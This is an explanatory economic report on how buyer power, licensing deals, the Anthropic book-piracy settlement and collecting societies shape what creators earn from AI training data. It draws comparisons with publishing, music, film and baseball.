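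In the January 2026 draft, by Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, the underpayment came from the overlap between creators' works together with the firm's market power. In the July version, which Dai co-wrote, market power alone causes the underpayment, and overlap determines which creators bear it. The later explanation is more encouraging for policy, because governments can act against a dominant buyer but can't make novels less alike. But it doesn't help creators of similar works much, because even a fair price for a redundant work is low.

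Dai and colleagues also look at the longer run, assuming that the firm pays everyone the same price because it can't tell who is original. As imitators come to rely on AI tools, their work adds almost nothing new. The price then can't exceed the full value of a unit of original effort multiplied by the proportion of sellers who are original. With nine imitators for each original creator, the limit is a tenth of the full value. Original creators may leave, and the price doesn't rise to bring them back. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this would not happen if the firm could pay according to originality. Developers can already do that to some extent, by hiring known experts or licensing particular publications.

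The model's main weakness as a forecast is that it assumes creators depend entirely on the AI firm for income. A novelist also sells books to readers. If AI licensing is a minor part of her income, a low fee costs her money but probably doesn't halve her effort.

### An intermediary that bargains for everyone

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates with the firm for all the creators together. Raising the price per unit to the efficient level isn't enough. If all the creators are original, that price gives them the full value of their work, so the firm makes no profit, can't cover the intermediary's running costs and rejects the deal. The intermediary therefore uses a two-part tariff: a price per unit high enough to get the right amount of effort from creators, and a lump sum, payable in either direction, that divides the gain.

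An example with one wholly original creator shows the difference. Each unit of her effort adds 1 to the firm's revenue, and h units cost her h²/2. The intermediary has no running costs, and the two sides have equal bargaining power.

| Arrangement | Effort | Payment to creator | Creator's cost | Creator's gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sets the price | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
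| Efficient price, no lump sum | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intermediary with two-part tariff | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The intermediary triples the creator's payment and doubles her gain after costs, without reducing the firm's profit. But the last row assumes that both sides get nothing if the talks fail. If the firm could go back to buying from creators individually, each side would be sure of its gain in the first row, and they would bargain only over the remaining 0.125. The creator's gain would then be about 0.19, so the intermediary's bargaining strength depends on creators not selling separately.

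The benefit of an intermediary also depends on information that nobody has. In the model, the intermediary knows how original each creator is, what her effort costs and what she could earn elsewhere. It divides the creators' share using weights inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value. In practice, methods for measuring one work's contribution to a model are unreliable, and creators would have reason to exaggerate their originality. Dai and colleagues treat full information as a benchmark and leave out conflicts of interest between the intermediary and its members. Some of the benefit would survive with cruder information, because an intermediary that divided the money badly could still negotiate a larger total.

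Existing collecting societies, such as ASCAP and BMI in American music, mainly reduce transaction costs. Dai and colleagues point out that an intermediary designed to resist a powerful buyer would probably need an antitrust exemption, because independent sellers who set a price together can look like a cartel. They leave open whether creators would have to join. Setting the price may also become harder. An intermediary could now compare its price with what readers pay for a book, but it would lose that comparison if people came to write mainly for AI firms.

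### How licences can reduce the number of buyers

The cost of licences can keep startups out of the market, and Peukert describes a cycle that reduces the number of buyers further. Creators who receive nothing put their work behind paywalls or publish less. Smaller developers can't afford the private archives, so they have to train on older and narrower data. Their models fall behind, and some of the companies close. With fewer buyers left, licence fees fall.

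Suppose a society's works are worth 20 to each of two large developers and 4 to each of ten small ones, and a custom contract costs any developer 5 in lawyers and engineering. The small developers don't buy, because the contract costs more than the works are worth to them. Each large developer has a net gain of 15, which it splits evenly with the society, so the society collects 7.5 from each, or 15 in total. If a standard licence cuts the contract cost to 1, the society collects 9.5 from each large developer and 1.5 from each small one, or 34 in total.

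Legal uncertainty can have a similar effect. Cooper and colleagues argue that it favours companies with large legal departments. They cite an audit of AI data repositories in which about 65% of datasets had missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information. A large developer can pay people to check licences, or risk a lawsuit, more easily than a startup can.

Peukert proposes a compulsory or collective licence on the same terms for every developer, but the fee need not be flat. In the example, charging everyone 9.5 would exclude the small developers just as effectively as the legal costs did. Peukert therefore expects large companies to pay more of the total.

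Cooper and colleagues think collective licensing would largely move transaction costs to the organisation that has to find rightsholders and divide the money, rather than remove them. This is a serious problem for paying creators, but it matters less for whether startups can enter the market. A startup would still sign one contract instead of hundreds, and the organisation could spread its administrative costs over all its licensees.

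Standard terms may not bring in many new developers of the largest general models, because the cost of computing power is probably a bigger obstacle for them than the cost of licences. They should matter more for companies building specialised music, image or legal tools, which need less computing power and depend more on particular collections.

The number of buyers also matters less to creators' income once a standard fee replaces negotiation. If every developer pays the same percentage of its revenue, two developers pay as much in total as twenty with the same combined revenue. Twenty might well have less combined revenue, because competition tends to lower the prices that developers charge their customers.

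## What happened to pay in publishing, music and film when buyers were few?

Publishing, recorded music and film have each had a few large buyers for decades. Their history suggests how much creators lose when a buyer disappears, and which sellers have done well anyway. None of these markets closely matches the one for AI training data. For example, a publisher usually buys exclusive rights to a book, whereas several AI developers can license the same book.

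### Bidding for books

In November 2020 Penguin Random House, the largest book publisher in the United States, agreed to buy Simon & Schuster, the third largest, for $2.175 billion. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal because it expected the merged company to pay authors less. Judge Florence Pan agreed in 2022 after a twelve-day trial. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), is unusually detailed about how competition affects what creators earn.

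The case centred on advances, which are payments against future royalties that authors keep even if their books never earn them back. The government's economist, Nicholas Hill, testified that more than 85% of contracts for expected bestsellers never earn back the advance, so for those authors the advance is in effect the price of the book. The government defined the market as the US publishing rights to "anticipated top-selling books", which it identified by an advance of at least $250,000. Such books made up 2% of acquisitions but 70% of spending on advances, or about $1 billion a year. The five largest publishers held 91% of this market. The merged company would have held 49%, and the merger would have raised the Herfindahl index of market concentration by 891 points to 3,111.

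In the main model, Hill treated every sale as an auction in which the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If the two merging companies would have come first and second, the third-highest bid sets the price after the merger, which could reduce the author's advance. In one contest, the two companies were the only bidders and pushed the advance from $6 million to $8 million. Hill estimated that they would be the top two bidders for about 12% of books. The publishers' economist, Edward Snyder, estimated 6% to 7%, using a smaller sample from literary agents.

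The model predicted that advances would fall by about 4% ($44,000) for Penguin Random House authors and 11.5% ($105,000) for Simon & Schuster authors. Hill's other models predicted falls of 3.7% to 7.4% for the first group and 6.4% to 19.2% for the second. Other figures in the ruling imply that the two companies had about 37% and 12% of the market. If those are shares of spending, authors would lose roughly $30 million a year under the main model, or 3% of the $1 billion. The losses are large for the authors concerned, but the estimate is for a drop from five big bidders to four, so it is weak evidence about a market with only two.

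The publishers replied that the $250,000 threshold was arbitrary, that head-to-head contests were too rare to matter, and that rival publishers would keep bidding as before. They also argued that savings from the merger would let the company pay more. Markus Dohle, who ran Penguin Random House, promised agents that its imprints, the editorial brands inside a publisher, would bid against Simon & Schuster's even with no outside bidder. Judge Pan gave this promise no weight because it would have been unprofitable to keep and because emails showed that the company's existing imprints already coordinated bids to hold prices down. She also noted that Hill got similar results with other thresholds, and that rivals could win books for less without changing their bidding strategies. The sale collapsed that November. The investment firm KKR later bought Simon & Schuster, so authors still have five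 large bidders.

Those five compete hard on advances but hardly at all on other terms. In the early years of e-books, publishers cut the e-book royalty from 50% to 25%. They also stopped buying books without the audio rights and began paying advances in four instalments instead of two. Judge Pan concluded that they were tacitly coordinating. An author whose book sells slowly for twenty years may lose more from the halved e-book royalty than from a slightly smaller advance.

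The ruling is less informative about ordinary authors. Authors Alliance's *Opinion Released in U.S. v. Bertelsmann* (2022) objects that publishing works differently for the other 98% of books, and the publishing analyst Jane Friedman, in *IMHO*, doubts that the case has much bearing on the average author's earnings. Market shares support them. Publishers outside the big five had 45% of the market for advances below $250,000, against 9% above that level. Ordinary authors therefore have more potential buyers than star authors but earn far less, so the number of buyers can't explain the gap.

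### When the number of employers really changed

Hill's figures are predictions about a merger that never happened. Evidence on completed mergers comes mostly from outside the arts. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt (2021), in *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, compared pay in American towns with and without hospital mergers. Four years after mergers that greatly increased concentration, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8% less than they otherwise would have. The mergers had no clear effect on the pay of workers whose skills were useful in other industries, such as cleaners and cafeteria staff. Pay losses were smaller where unions were strong.

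Baseball is closer to entertainment, and there the change went the other way, from one buyer to several. Until the mid-1970s, a "reserve clause" in players' contracts tied each player to a single club. *Pay and Performance in Major League Baseball* (Scully 1974) estimated that average players received about 20% of their net contribution to club revenue, and stars about 15%. An arbitrator ended the system in December 1975, and clubs then had to bid for experienced players. The average salary rose from about $51,500 in 1976 to about $144,000 in 1980, nearly double after inflation. Rising revenue explains some of this increase, but hardly all of it.

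These effects differ so much because a hospital merger removes one of several employers, whereas the reserve clause had left each player with only one. Baseball players were also hard to replace, unlike most writers of training data, and only one of the clubs bidding for a player could sign him.

Employers can also cooperate without merging. Animators sued Disney, DreamWorks, Sony and other studios, alleging that they had agreed not to recruit one another's staff, and the studios settled for about $169 million in 2016 and 2017. The settlement amount doesn't measure lost pay, but the case suggests that five separate buyers may act like fewer.

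### Audible's terms

Amazon is the largest seller of both e-books and audiobooks in the United States, and its terms for self-published authors differ between the two. Since 2010 it has paid 70% of the price of most e-books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99. It announced that rate a week before Apple unveiled the iPad and an e-book store that also paid 70%. But Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, has cut its rates. It once paid a royalty of 50%, rising with sales to as much as 90%, to authors who sold only through it and its partners. In 2014 it cut their royalty to a flat 40% and paid non-exclusive authors 25%.

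In *Audible's new royalty model brings more ways to earn* (2026), ACX, the Audible service for self-published authors, lists the new royalty rates as 50% for exclusive titles and 30% for non-exclusive ones. The new exclusive rate equals the starting rate on the scale used before 2014. Audible announced the new model in 2024, after Spotify had begun to include audiobooks in its subscriptions. Competition from Spotify may have helped bring about the change, as may public criticism from the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson, which Kindlepreneur's *Audible Royalty Changes* places shortly before the announcement.

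A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher payment, because the new model also changes what the rate applies to. According to PYMNTS's *Audible Says New Royalty Model Monetizes More Content*, Audible adds the value of a member's plan to any extra credits she used and divides the total among the titles she listened to that month. Suppose her plan is worth $15, and she spends her credit on one novel and also listens to two titles from the all-you-can-listen catalogue. If Audible divides the money equally, each author gets 50% of $5, or $2.50. Under the old model, the novelist would have received 40% of the full $15, or $6. Audible now pays out more, $7.50 instead of $6, but the novelist's payment falls by more than half.

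This may be why accounts of the change conflict. Audible expected most creators to earn more, according to ACX's *Audible's New Royalty Model* (2025), but authors launched a petition in August 2025 asking it to revise the model, as Friedman reports in *Audible's Royalty Shake-Up*. Whether or not average pay rises, authors have little choice, because Audible is ending the old terms at the end of 2026 and creators who want it to keep selling their titles must enrol in the new ones.

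### Why streaming did not squeeze the labels

Music has few buyers at two levels. Artists sell to record labels, and Universal, Sony and Warner (the majors) account for over 70% of UK streams. Labels then sell to a few streaming services, of which Spotify is the largest. Music Week's *'Streaming needs a complete reset'* reported that a parliamentary committee asked in 2021 for an investigation of the majors' dominance. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, collected the majors' contracts and accounts. Its *Music and streaming market study final report* (2022) concluded that a lack of competition was probably not the main cause of artists' low pay, and the CMA decided against a full investigation.

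Artists' terms improved while the market stayed concentrated. The figures below, from the CMA's *Music and streaming final report*, cover albums and other multi-track deals that the majors signed with new artists.

| Term | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average royalty rate | 19.7% | 23.3% |
| Contracts that give the label permanent ownership | 66.0% | 26.4% |
| Average advance, in 2021 prices | £147,500 | £153,200 |

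The CMA also found no substantial and sustained excess profits at the majors. Artists now have better alternatives, because they can release recordings themselves at little or no cost, and some already have a following when they approach a label. But these averages cover only 110 contracts in 2021 and leave out artists still on older deals. The CMA was asking whether more competition would free up more money, and it left the government to decide whether the existing split was fair.

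Music streaming services are also few, yet many of them had low or negative operating margins. Listeners expect every service to have all the music, so Spotify can't replace Universal's catalogue with Sony's. Because each major label's catalogue is indispensable, the majors can bargain strongly even with few buyers. Songwriters gained too, as the share of streaming revenue going to publishing rights (rights in the song, not the recording) rose from about 8% in 2008 to 15% in 2021, although the earlier figure is only indicative. That increase came out of the services' share. The CMA expects any further large increase to come out of the labels' share, which the labels could resist.

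A developer of a general language model has no similar need for any one publisher's books. A company that sells AI music might need a major record label's catalogue more, if its customers want recognisable artists.

YouTube is more like an AI developer in that its users can upload music before it has a licence, and the law limits its liability until it learns that the material is unauthorised. Labels complained that this "safe harbour" let it pay less. The CMA compared its payments with those of Spotify's free, advertising-funded service. In 2017, YouTube would have had to pay out over 20 percentage points more of its UK music revenue to match Spotify's rate. By 2021 the gap was well under 5 points, or less than £5 million. Rightsholders' weaker legal position therefore coincided with lower payments, but most of the gap closed within four years, even though the UK had not adopted the EU's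 stricter rules for such platforms.

Later gains in Britain came from political pressure. In July 2025 labels adopted principles that ministers had helped to negotiate. They include a recommendation to disregard advances not yet recouped on certain contracts from before 2000, so that older artists start receiving royalties, according to the UK government's *New label-led measures to boost income for UK music creators*. A minister told Parliament that session musicians' fees would rise by 40% for pop and 15% for classical work (Parallel Parliament, *Music*, 2026). The principles don't require labels to renegotiate old contracts. The Music Producers Guild complains that Universal and Warner have refused to write off advances on a rolling basis, as Sony does.

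### Strikes and residuals

American film and television writers face something close to a single buyer, because the major studios negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. The writers also negotiate together, through the Writers Guild of America, and can strike.

In 2023 about 11,500 writers struck for 148 days. Their guild valued the resulting contract at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. By that estimate, the contract was worth about $20,000 a year per writer, about $13,000 more than the studios' earlier offer. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days the same year.

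Much of the argument was over residuals, which are payments to writers, actors and directors when a studio reuses their work. Repeats on broadcast television had generated residuals for decades, but a Netflix series stays available all the time, so it has no repeats. The writers won higher residuals for foreign streaming and a bonus for popular shows. An hour-long episode earns an extra $16,415 if viewing in its first 90 days is equivalent to at least a fifth of the service's US subscribers. The actors won a similar bonus, worth about $40 million a year, and a quarter of it goes into a fund for performers on shows other than the hits.

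The studios needed new scripts, so writers could bargain by withholding them. They had less power over work they had already delivered. After the actors' strike of 1960, studios agreed to pay residuals on television showings of films made from that year onwards. For older films, the actors settled for a lump sum of $2.25 million towards a pension and health plan. Novelists whose books developers have already copied are in the same position as the actors in those older films, because stopping work would not undo the copying. The screenwriters' 2023 contract did not set a fee for AI training. It only reserved the guild's right to argue that using scripts for training breaks the contract or the law.

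Most creators could not legally copy the writers' strategy. US labour law protects employees who bargain together, and antitrust law exempts their unions but has no general exemption for independent contractors. Freelance illustrators who agreed on a minimum price could therefore face a price-fixing case. The protection depends on employment status rather than bargaining power. Screenwriters normally work as employees, and the studio owns the copyright. Playwrights keep the copyright in their plays and license them, which makes them contractors, so their guild can't bargain or strike as a union.

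Large companies are no freer to band together. Five of the six biggest US publishers joined Apple in a scheme to raise e-book prices, partly to escape Amazon's low prices, and the courts held it illegal. The European Commission relaxed its position slightly in 2022, when it said it would not act against collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone and deal with a much stronger buyer.

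### Chokepoint Capitalism

Rebecca Giblin, a copyright scholar, and Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, argue in *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022) that buyer power is the main reason creators are poor. Large companies lock in audiences, then use their position between audiences and creators to take most of the money. In Pluralistic's *What is Chokepoint Capitalism?* (2022), Doctorow argues that more copyright doesn't help. He compares it to giving more lunch money to a child whose bullies take it every day, which only enriches the bullies. Authors who gain a new right will have to sign it over in their next contract, as they did with audio rights.

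The remedies in *Chokepoint Capitalism* concern contracts and bargaining more than copyright. The summary from its publisher, Beacon Press, lists transparency rights, collective action, minimum wages for creative work, and "radical interoperability", which would let users leave a platform without losing what they have bought.

Critics on the left think this doesn't go far enough. In *Freeing the arts from the markets* (2023), Lizzie O'Shea, a lawyer who read the manuscript, asks whether the problem is markets themselves, since monopolies are quite normal under capitalism. *Cultural industries have been captured by billionaires*, a review in The Conversation, criticizes the book for not considering culture as a public service, like health or education.

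Artists' average royalty rate at the major music labels was 26.3% in 2021, so about a quarter of each extra pound from streaming reached them or went towards paying off their advances. If the lunch-money story were literally true, they would have got nothing from streaming's growth. This still supports a weaker version of the argument, because three quarters of the extra money did not go to artists. Audible's terms and the publishers' uniform e-book royalty fit the book's account better, because in both cases the buyers set a rate and creators had nowhere better to go.

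### Too many creators, or too few stars?

Creative work may pay badly because so many people want to do it, rather than because buyers are few. They accept less than they could earn elsewhere, and new people keep arriving. Another possible cause is that a few performers take most of the income. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen pointed out that when one performance can reach everyone at almost no extra cost, a slightly more popular performer can take most of the market. Either cause would keep typical incomes low even if hundreds of buyers competed.

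Music is a rough test of how oversupply affects pay. The number of artists with UK streams rose from about 218,000 in 2014 to 424,000 in 2020, but the top 10% received about 98% of streams throughout. The newcomers at the bottom, many of them probably hobbyists, took too little to reduce anyone else's income by much. They pull down average income, so the average understates what people trying to earn a living make. Concentration at the top matters more, as the major labels' 2021 payments to UK artists for UK streaming show.

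| UK artists with the majors, 2021 | Number | Total | Average | Average if the royalty rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest artists | 387 | £38.6 million | £99,600 | £199,200 |
| Everyone else | about 21,500 | £8.6 million | £400 | £800 |

Doubling the rate would leave the labels with less than half of the revenue, a bigger change than any competition authority is likely to make. The other 21,500 artists would still average only £800 before overseas streaming, which brings in at least as much again. Doubling the rate might therefore raise their worldwide average from around £800 to £1,600, which would be welcome but not enough to live on.

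Buyer power affects the rate and the creators' share in the income formula. The measured losses range from a few percent for authors and nurses to most of a player's value in baseball. Popularity determines how the resulting money is divided among creators, and the differences there are far larger, with the top group of artists averaging about 250 times as much as the rest.

The explanations also reinforce each other, because the markdown is largest for people who would write for almost nothing. The reviewer in The Conversation similarly argues that people's attachment to creative work leads to an oversupply that corporations can exploit.

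## What have AI developers paid so far?

AI developers and rightsholders rarely publish the prices in their contracts, so any record of payments is partial. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* lists 73 deals from 2016 to 2025, taken from company filings and press reports and cross-checked against other researchers' lists. The paper warns that its list leaves out private contracts and leans towards large, English-language and American deals. The list is also out of date, since Jurcys and Fenwick counted about 280 deals by April 2026.

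News publishers sold in 26 of the 73 deals, image libraries in 16 and academic publishers in 15. Another 14 involved user-generated material, ranging from Reddit posts to voice actors' recordings. OpenAI bought in 24 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity, an AI search company, in 3, while 8 buyers are unknown. OpenAI may lead partly because it tends to announce its deals.

A few entries on the list are not licences. They include the court cases between The New York Times and OpenAI and between Getty Images and Stability AI. The earliest entries are agreements between Google's DeepMind and British hospitals, which don't involve creative work.

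### What the published prices add up to

Only 16 of the deals have a published price. One is HarperCollins's payment per book, and the other 15 add up to $677.3 million. News accounts for $292 million of that, academic publishing for $119 million, images for $106 million, online platforms for $87.5 million and health data for $72.8 million. No music deal on the list has a published price.

The total mixes contracts of different lengths. It includes $250 million for five years of News Corp's journalism but only one year of Google's payments to Reddit. Counting only one year of the News Corp deal and leaving out health data lowers the total to about $400 million, which still assumes that every other buyer paid in full within a year. But the total uses the low end of the range for four Shutterstock deals, and using the high end would add $100 million.

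The prices also differ in reliability. Wiley and Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, gave theirs to investors. Shutterstock's finance chief gave Reuters a range for its deals with large technology companies. The News Corp figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, and includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's technology. Auditors check a listed company's total revenue but don't normally report on single contracts, so none of the deal prices below is itself an audited figure.

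Reported sums can also mislead. Reddit's share prospectus gave $203 million as the total value of its data licences, under contracts lasting two to three years. The paper says Reddit had already received that amount by early 2024, when most of it was still to come.

The table shows the main deals with a known price, one music deal without one, and the Anthropic settlement. The label after each sum shows whether the figure came from the company, the press or a court.

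| Buyer | Seller | Use covered | Sum | Term | What creators received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | Answers in ChatGPT and improving products | About $250m (press) | 5 years | No announced share |
| Amazon | New York Times | Summaries in Amazon products and training | $20m–25m a year (press) | Several years | No announced share |
| Undisclosed | HarperCollins | Training on selected non-fiction | $5,000 a title (press) | 3 years | $2,500 a title |
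| Microsoft | Taylor & Francis | Access to academic texts | $10m at the start (company) | Several years | Not published |
| Undisclosed | Taylor & Francis | Academic texts | $65m (company) | Not published | Not published |
| Undisclosed | Wiley | Academic and professional books | $44m (company) | Not published | Not published |
| Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI | Shutterstock | Training | $25m–50m each (company, through the press) | Not published | A share through the Contributor Fund |
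| Undisclosed | Freepik | Training on images | $6m (press) | Not published | Not published |
| Stability AI | AudioSparx | Training a music generator | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Google | Reddit | Access to users' posts | $60m a year (press) | Not published | Nothing |
| Anthropic | Rightsholders in 482,460 books | Release of past claims, with no licence | $1.5bn (court) | One-off | About $1,560 a title where the publisher takes half |

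News Corp had about 24,000 employees when it signed with OpenAI, so the deal's $50 million a year comes to about $2,100 per employee. If the company shared all of it equally, each reporter would get more than the $1,000 minimum for a meaningful payment, but it has announced no plan to share any.

Academic authors have had little say over deals. According to an article in The Conversation, Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its authors' work without their knowledge. Cambridge University Press, by contrast, wrote to about 20,000 authors asking them to opt in. Academics usually write for a salary and reputation, so a small royalty may matter less to them than being asked for permission.

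In music, the biggest recent agreements ended lawsuits. Universal Music settled with Udio, an AI music generator, in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with its competitor Suno a month later. Both labels also agreed to license music for new products but kept the price secret, so their musicians have no public figure to check their royalty statements against.

### Schemes that pay individuals

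Six of the 73 deals share revenue with the people who supplied the material. Only HarperCollins's has a public price, $2,500, which is what one author gets for one book and not the total for the scheme. That is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that "creator royalties round to almost zero". Some of these schemes also don't pay creators directly. Perplexity, for example, shares revenue with news publishers, which decide what their journalists get.

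Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, which started in 2022, pays individuals. When a developer buys a dataset, Shutterstock puts part of the fee into the fund and divides it according to how much of each contributor's work was in the dataset. Shutterstock doesn't publish the total or the average payment, but the four deals in the table are worth $100 million to $200 million together, and it has more than two million contributors. Even if it passed on every dollar, the average contributor would get no more than $50 to $100 from these deals.

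The real average is probably much lower, since Shutterstock pays contributors between 15% and 40% of the price of an ordinary image sale. If it put 30% of the four deals into the fund, the average would be $15 to $30. Spread over about 400 million images, the same money comes to between 7.5 and 15 cents an image, so a photographer with 10,000 pictures would get $750 to $1,500. That is a fair sum, but it combines several developers' purchases, and a portfolio that size takes years to build.

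In 2023 Adobe paid a bonus to people whose stock pictures had helped to train Firefly, its image generator. The bonus depended on how many pictures each person had in Adobe's stock library and how many licences those pictures had sold over the previous year. Past sales are easy to count, but they measure what customers liked, which may have little to do with what the model learned.

ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, pays voice actors when customers use copies of their voices. Customers pick the voice from a list, so nobody has to trace influence through a model, which is the main obstacle to paying royalties for AI output. This only works where buyers want a particular person. People who use a general language model don't choose among the novelists whose books trained it, so their use doesn't show which novelists to pay.

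### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis in 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use but that keeping a pirated library was not, then let three writers sue on behalf of everyone with rights in the eligible books. For 482,460 books, damages under US law would have come to $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, or $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. In September 2025, three months before the trial was due, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

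Only some of the pirated books qualified for payment. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's identifier), and a US copyright registration within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before the download or within three months of publication. Authors whose publishers had never registered their books got nothing, though Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for the loss.

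Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had asked for to about $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) by Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals in publishing. Expenses, a reserve for running the settlement and $15,000 for each of the three lead plaintiffs brought total deductions to $122.5 million, or 8% of the fund. That is well below the 15% deduction assumed for a collecting society in the earlier illustration of creators' income.

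The remaining $1,377.5 million is divided equally among the 440,490 books for which somebody filed a claim, or $3,127 each before interest. Unclaimed money goes to the other claimants and not back to Anthropic, so each additional book claimed lowered the payment per book. Eleven days before the deadline, rightsholders had claimed only 54% of the books, and the payment would have been about $4,876 each. Late claims raised the rate to 91.3%, against about 10% in a typical class action, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

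Anthropic is paying in instalments. By September 2026 it had deposited $1.05 billion, which had earned nearly $25 million in interest, Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*. From that money the administrator scheduled a first payment of $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the award, for the week of November 23. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) unofficially estimates the second payment at about $930. Anthropic had until September 2027 to deposit the last $450 million, but its stock-market listing on November 19 moved the deadline up to 30 days after the listing.

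### Who gets the $3,127

For most books from trade publishers and university presses, the author and publisher split the money equally by default. A sole author then gets about $1,100 in the first payment and $1,560 in total, while two co-authors would get a total of about $780 each. Authors who self-published, or who had recovered their rights in time, keep the whole amount.

Publishers get half because Judge Alsup defined the class to include them and estates alongside authors. Nobody had asked for that definition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Many authors resented the publishers' inclusion because they see themselves as the people the piracy harmed. But publishers also filed claims for books whose authors had not, and those authors can still receive their share.

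The split caused much confusion. In September 2026 the administrator showed claimants what others had claimed for the same books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) collected reports of dozens of publishers claiming too much. Some claimed a share of the payment for books whose rights had already returned to the author, and one author found 16 such claims. Others claimed 100% of the payment for books still in print. Many of these claims were mistakes. The head of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding over a bulk form, and HarperCollins withdrew claims on books it no longer controlled. Literary agencies were also listed as claimants, though several said they had never filed a claim.

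Corrections were slow because staff had to review every one by hand. Authors who had fixed an entry sometimes found later that the old error had returned, and the administrator extended the time for resolving disputes from 30 days to 60.

Authors and publishers have disagreed about how to split some of the payments. The Authors Guild thinks that an author who recovered her rights before August 10, 2022, the settlement's official download date, should normally get the full payment, while a publisher that still held them on that date may have a valid claim. The equal split does not apply to educational books, for which Wiley and Pearson have claimed between 75% and 90%. One writer of "For Dummies" guides complained in a comment on Writer Beware that Wiley had classified them as educational and claimed 90%, though ordinary bookshops sell them. At that rate an author would get about $310 a book,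 instead of $1,560 under the equal split.

Books without a dispute are paid first. The Authors Guild expects payments for books held up by errors, or by a dispute between two publishers, to follow in December. If an author and a publisher can't agree, a court-appointed special master makes the final decision. Three appeals could complicate payments further. Three law firms filed two of them over fees, and a class member filed the third, which objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things.

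### Why $3,000 is not the price of training on a book

The settlement does not set a going rate for training licences, although HarperCollins's licence pays a similar amount. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) between the plaintiffs and Anthropic expressly gives no licence to train. It settles claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books up to August 25, 2025, including past training, and leaves authors free to sue over later copying or over what Anthropic's models produce. The settlement payment will not recur, but HarperCollins's buyer may renew its licence.

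The amount also has little to do with a book's value to Claude. Every claimed title gets the same sum, whether it is a bestseller or a forgotten manual, and a book without a timely registration gets nothing, however useful it was. Anthropic paid to avoid a verdict that could have run to tens of billions of dollars. Judge Alsup approved of buying books and scanning them, so developers can avoid similar payments in future by acquiring their copies lawfully.

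More payments for past piracy may follow. In October 2026 more than 200 plaintiffs joined four suits against Meta over training on pirated books, according to Writer Beware. ClaimsHero, the company that recruited them, and its law firms will take 35% of any recovery plus expenses, so the plaintiffs would need to win considerably more per book than the Anthropic authors to keep as much.

### Payments beside revenue and computing costs

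The Anthropic settlement alone is more than twice the $677.3 million total for the priced licensing deals, but it is less than 2% of the roughly $81 billion that the Associated Press says Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing.

The best comparison of ordinary licence payments with a developer's revenue and computing costs is for OpenAI in 2024. Its revenue that year was more than $3.5 billion, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that it spent about $7 billion on computing. Prices are known for three of its licences. The News Corp licence costs $50 million a year, the Axel Springer deal was worth at least $20 million, and the Shutterstock deal cost between $25 million and $50 million. If OpenAI paid the last two in full in a single year, the three would total about $120 million, counting Axel Springer at its minimum and Shutterstock at its maximum. That is about 3.4% of revenue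 and 1.7% of computing costs.

The list also includes 19 OpenAI deals without a price, not counting its disputes with the New York Times and over GitHub's code. If those deals averaged $10 million a year, which is only a guess, OpenAI's total licensing bill would have been about $310 million a year, or 9% of revenue. Many proposed levies would charge a lower rate. But most of the known news contracts pay a flat fee, which becomes a smaller share of revenue as revenue grows. OpenAI's revenue reached about $13 billion in 2025, and the same $310 million would have been 2.4% of that.

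Divided equally among two million creators, $310 million would come to $155 each, before any publisher or picture agency took its share.

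## How have collecting societies fared against large buyers?

A major record label can bargain alone because every streaming service needs its catalogue. Most songwriters and authors lack that power, so many have joined collecting societies. These societies have negotiated with radio networks, concert promoters and universities for decades, and some have done much better than others.

### Why creators formed societies

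In 1847 the French songwriter Ernest Bourget refused to pay his bill at a Paris café because its musicians were playing his songs without paying him. He won in court, and in 1851 he and other composers, lyricists and publishers founded SACEM, which still collects music fees in France. American composers and publishers founded a similar society, ASCAP, in 1914. Three years later one of its founders, Victor Herbert, won a Supreme Court ruling that a restaurant needed permission to play his music even if it charged nothing for admission.

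These legal rights were of little use to a composer acting alone, who couldn't visit every café. Gervais and Finlay (2026) explain in *Collective Management* that when a licence costs more to negotiate than it is worth, users either do without the work or use it without paying.

A blanket licence avoids these separate negotiations. A radio station usually pays a percentage of its revenue, regardless of how much of the society's music it plays, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2000 antitrust filing, *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion*.

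The blanket licence also gives songwriters bargaining power. A station can play someone else's song if one songwriter refuses permission, but if a whole society refuses, it has to check every record, jingle and piece of background music, and any mistake is an infringement. Concert promoters are in an even weaker position because they usually don't know in advance what an artist will sing.

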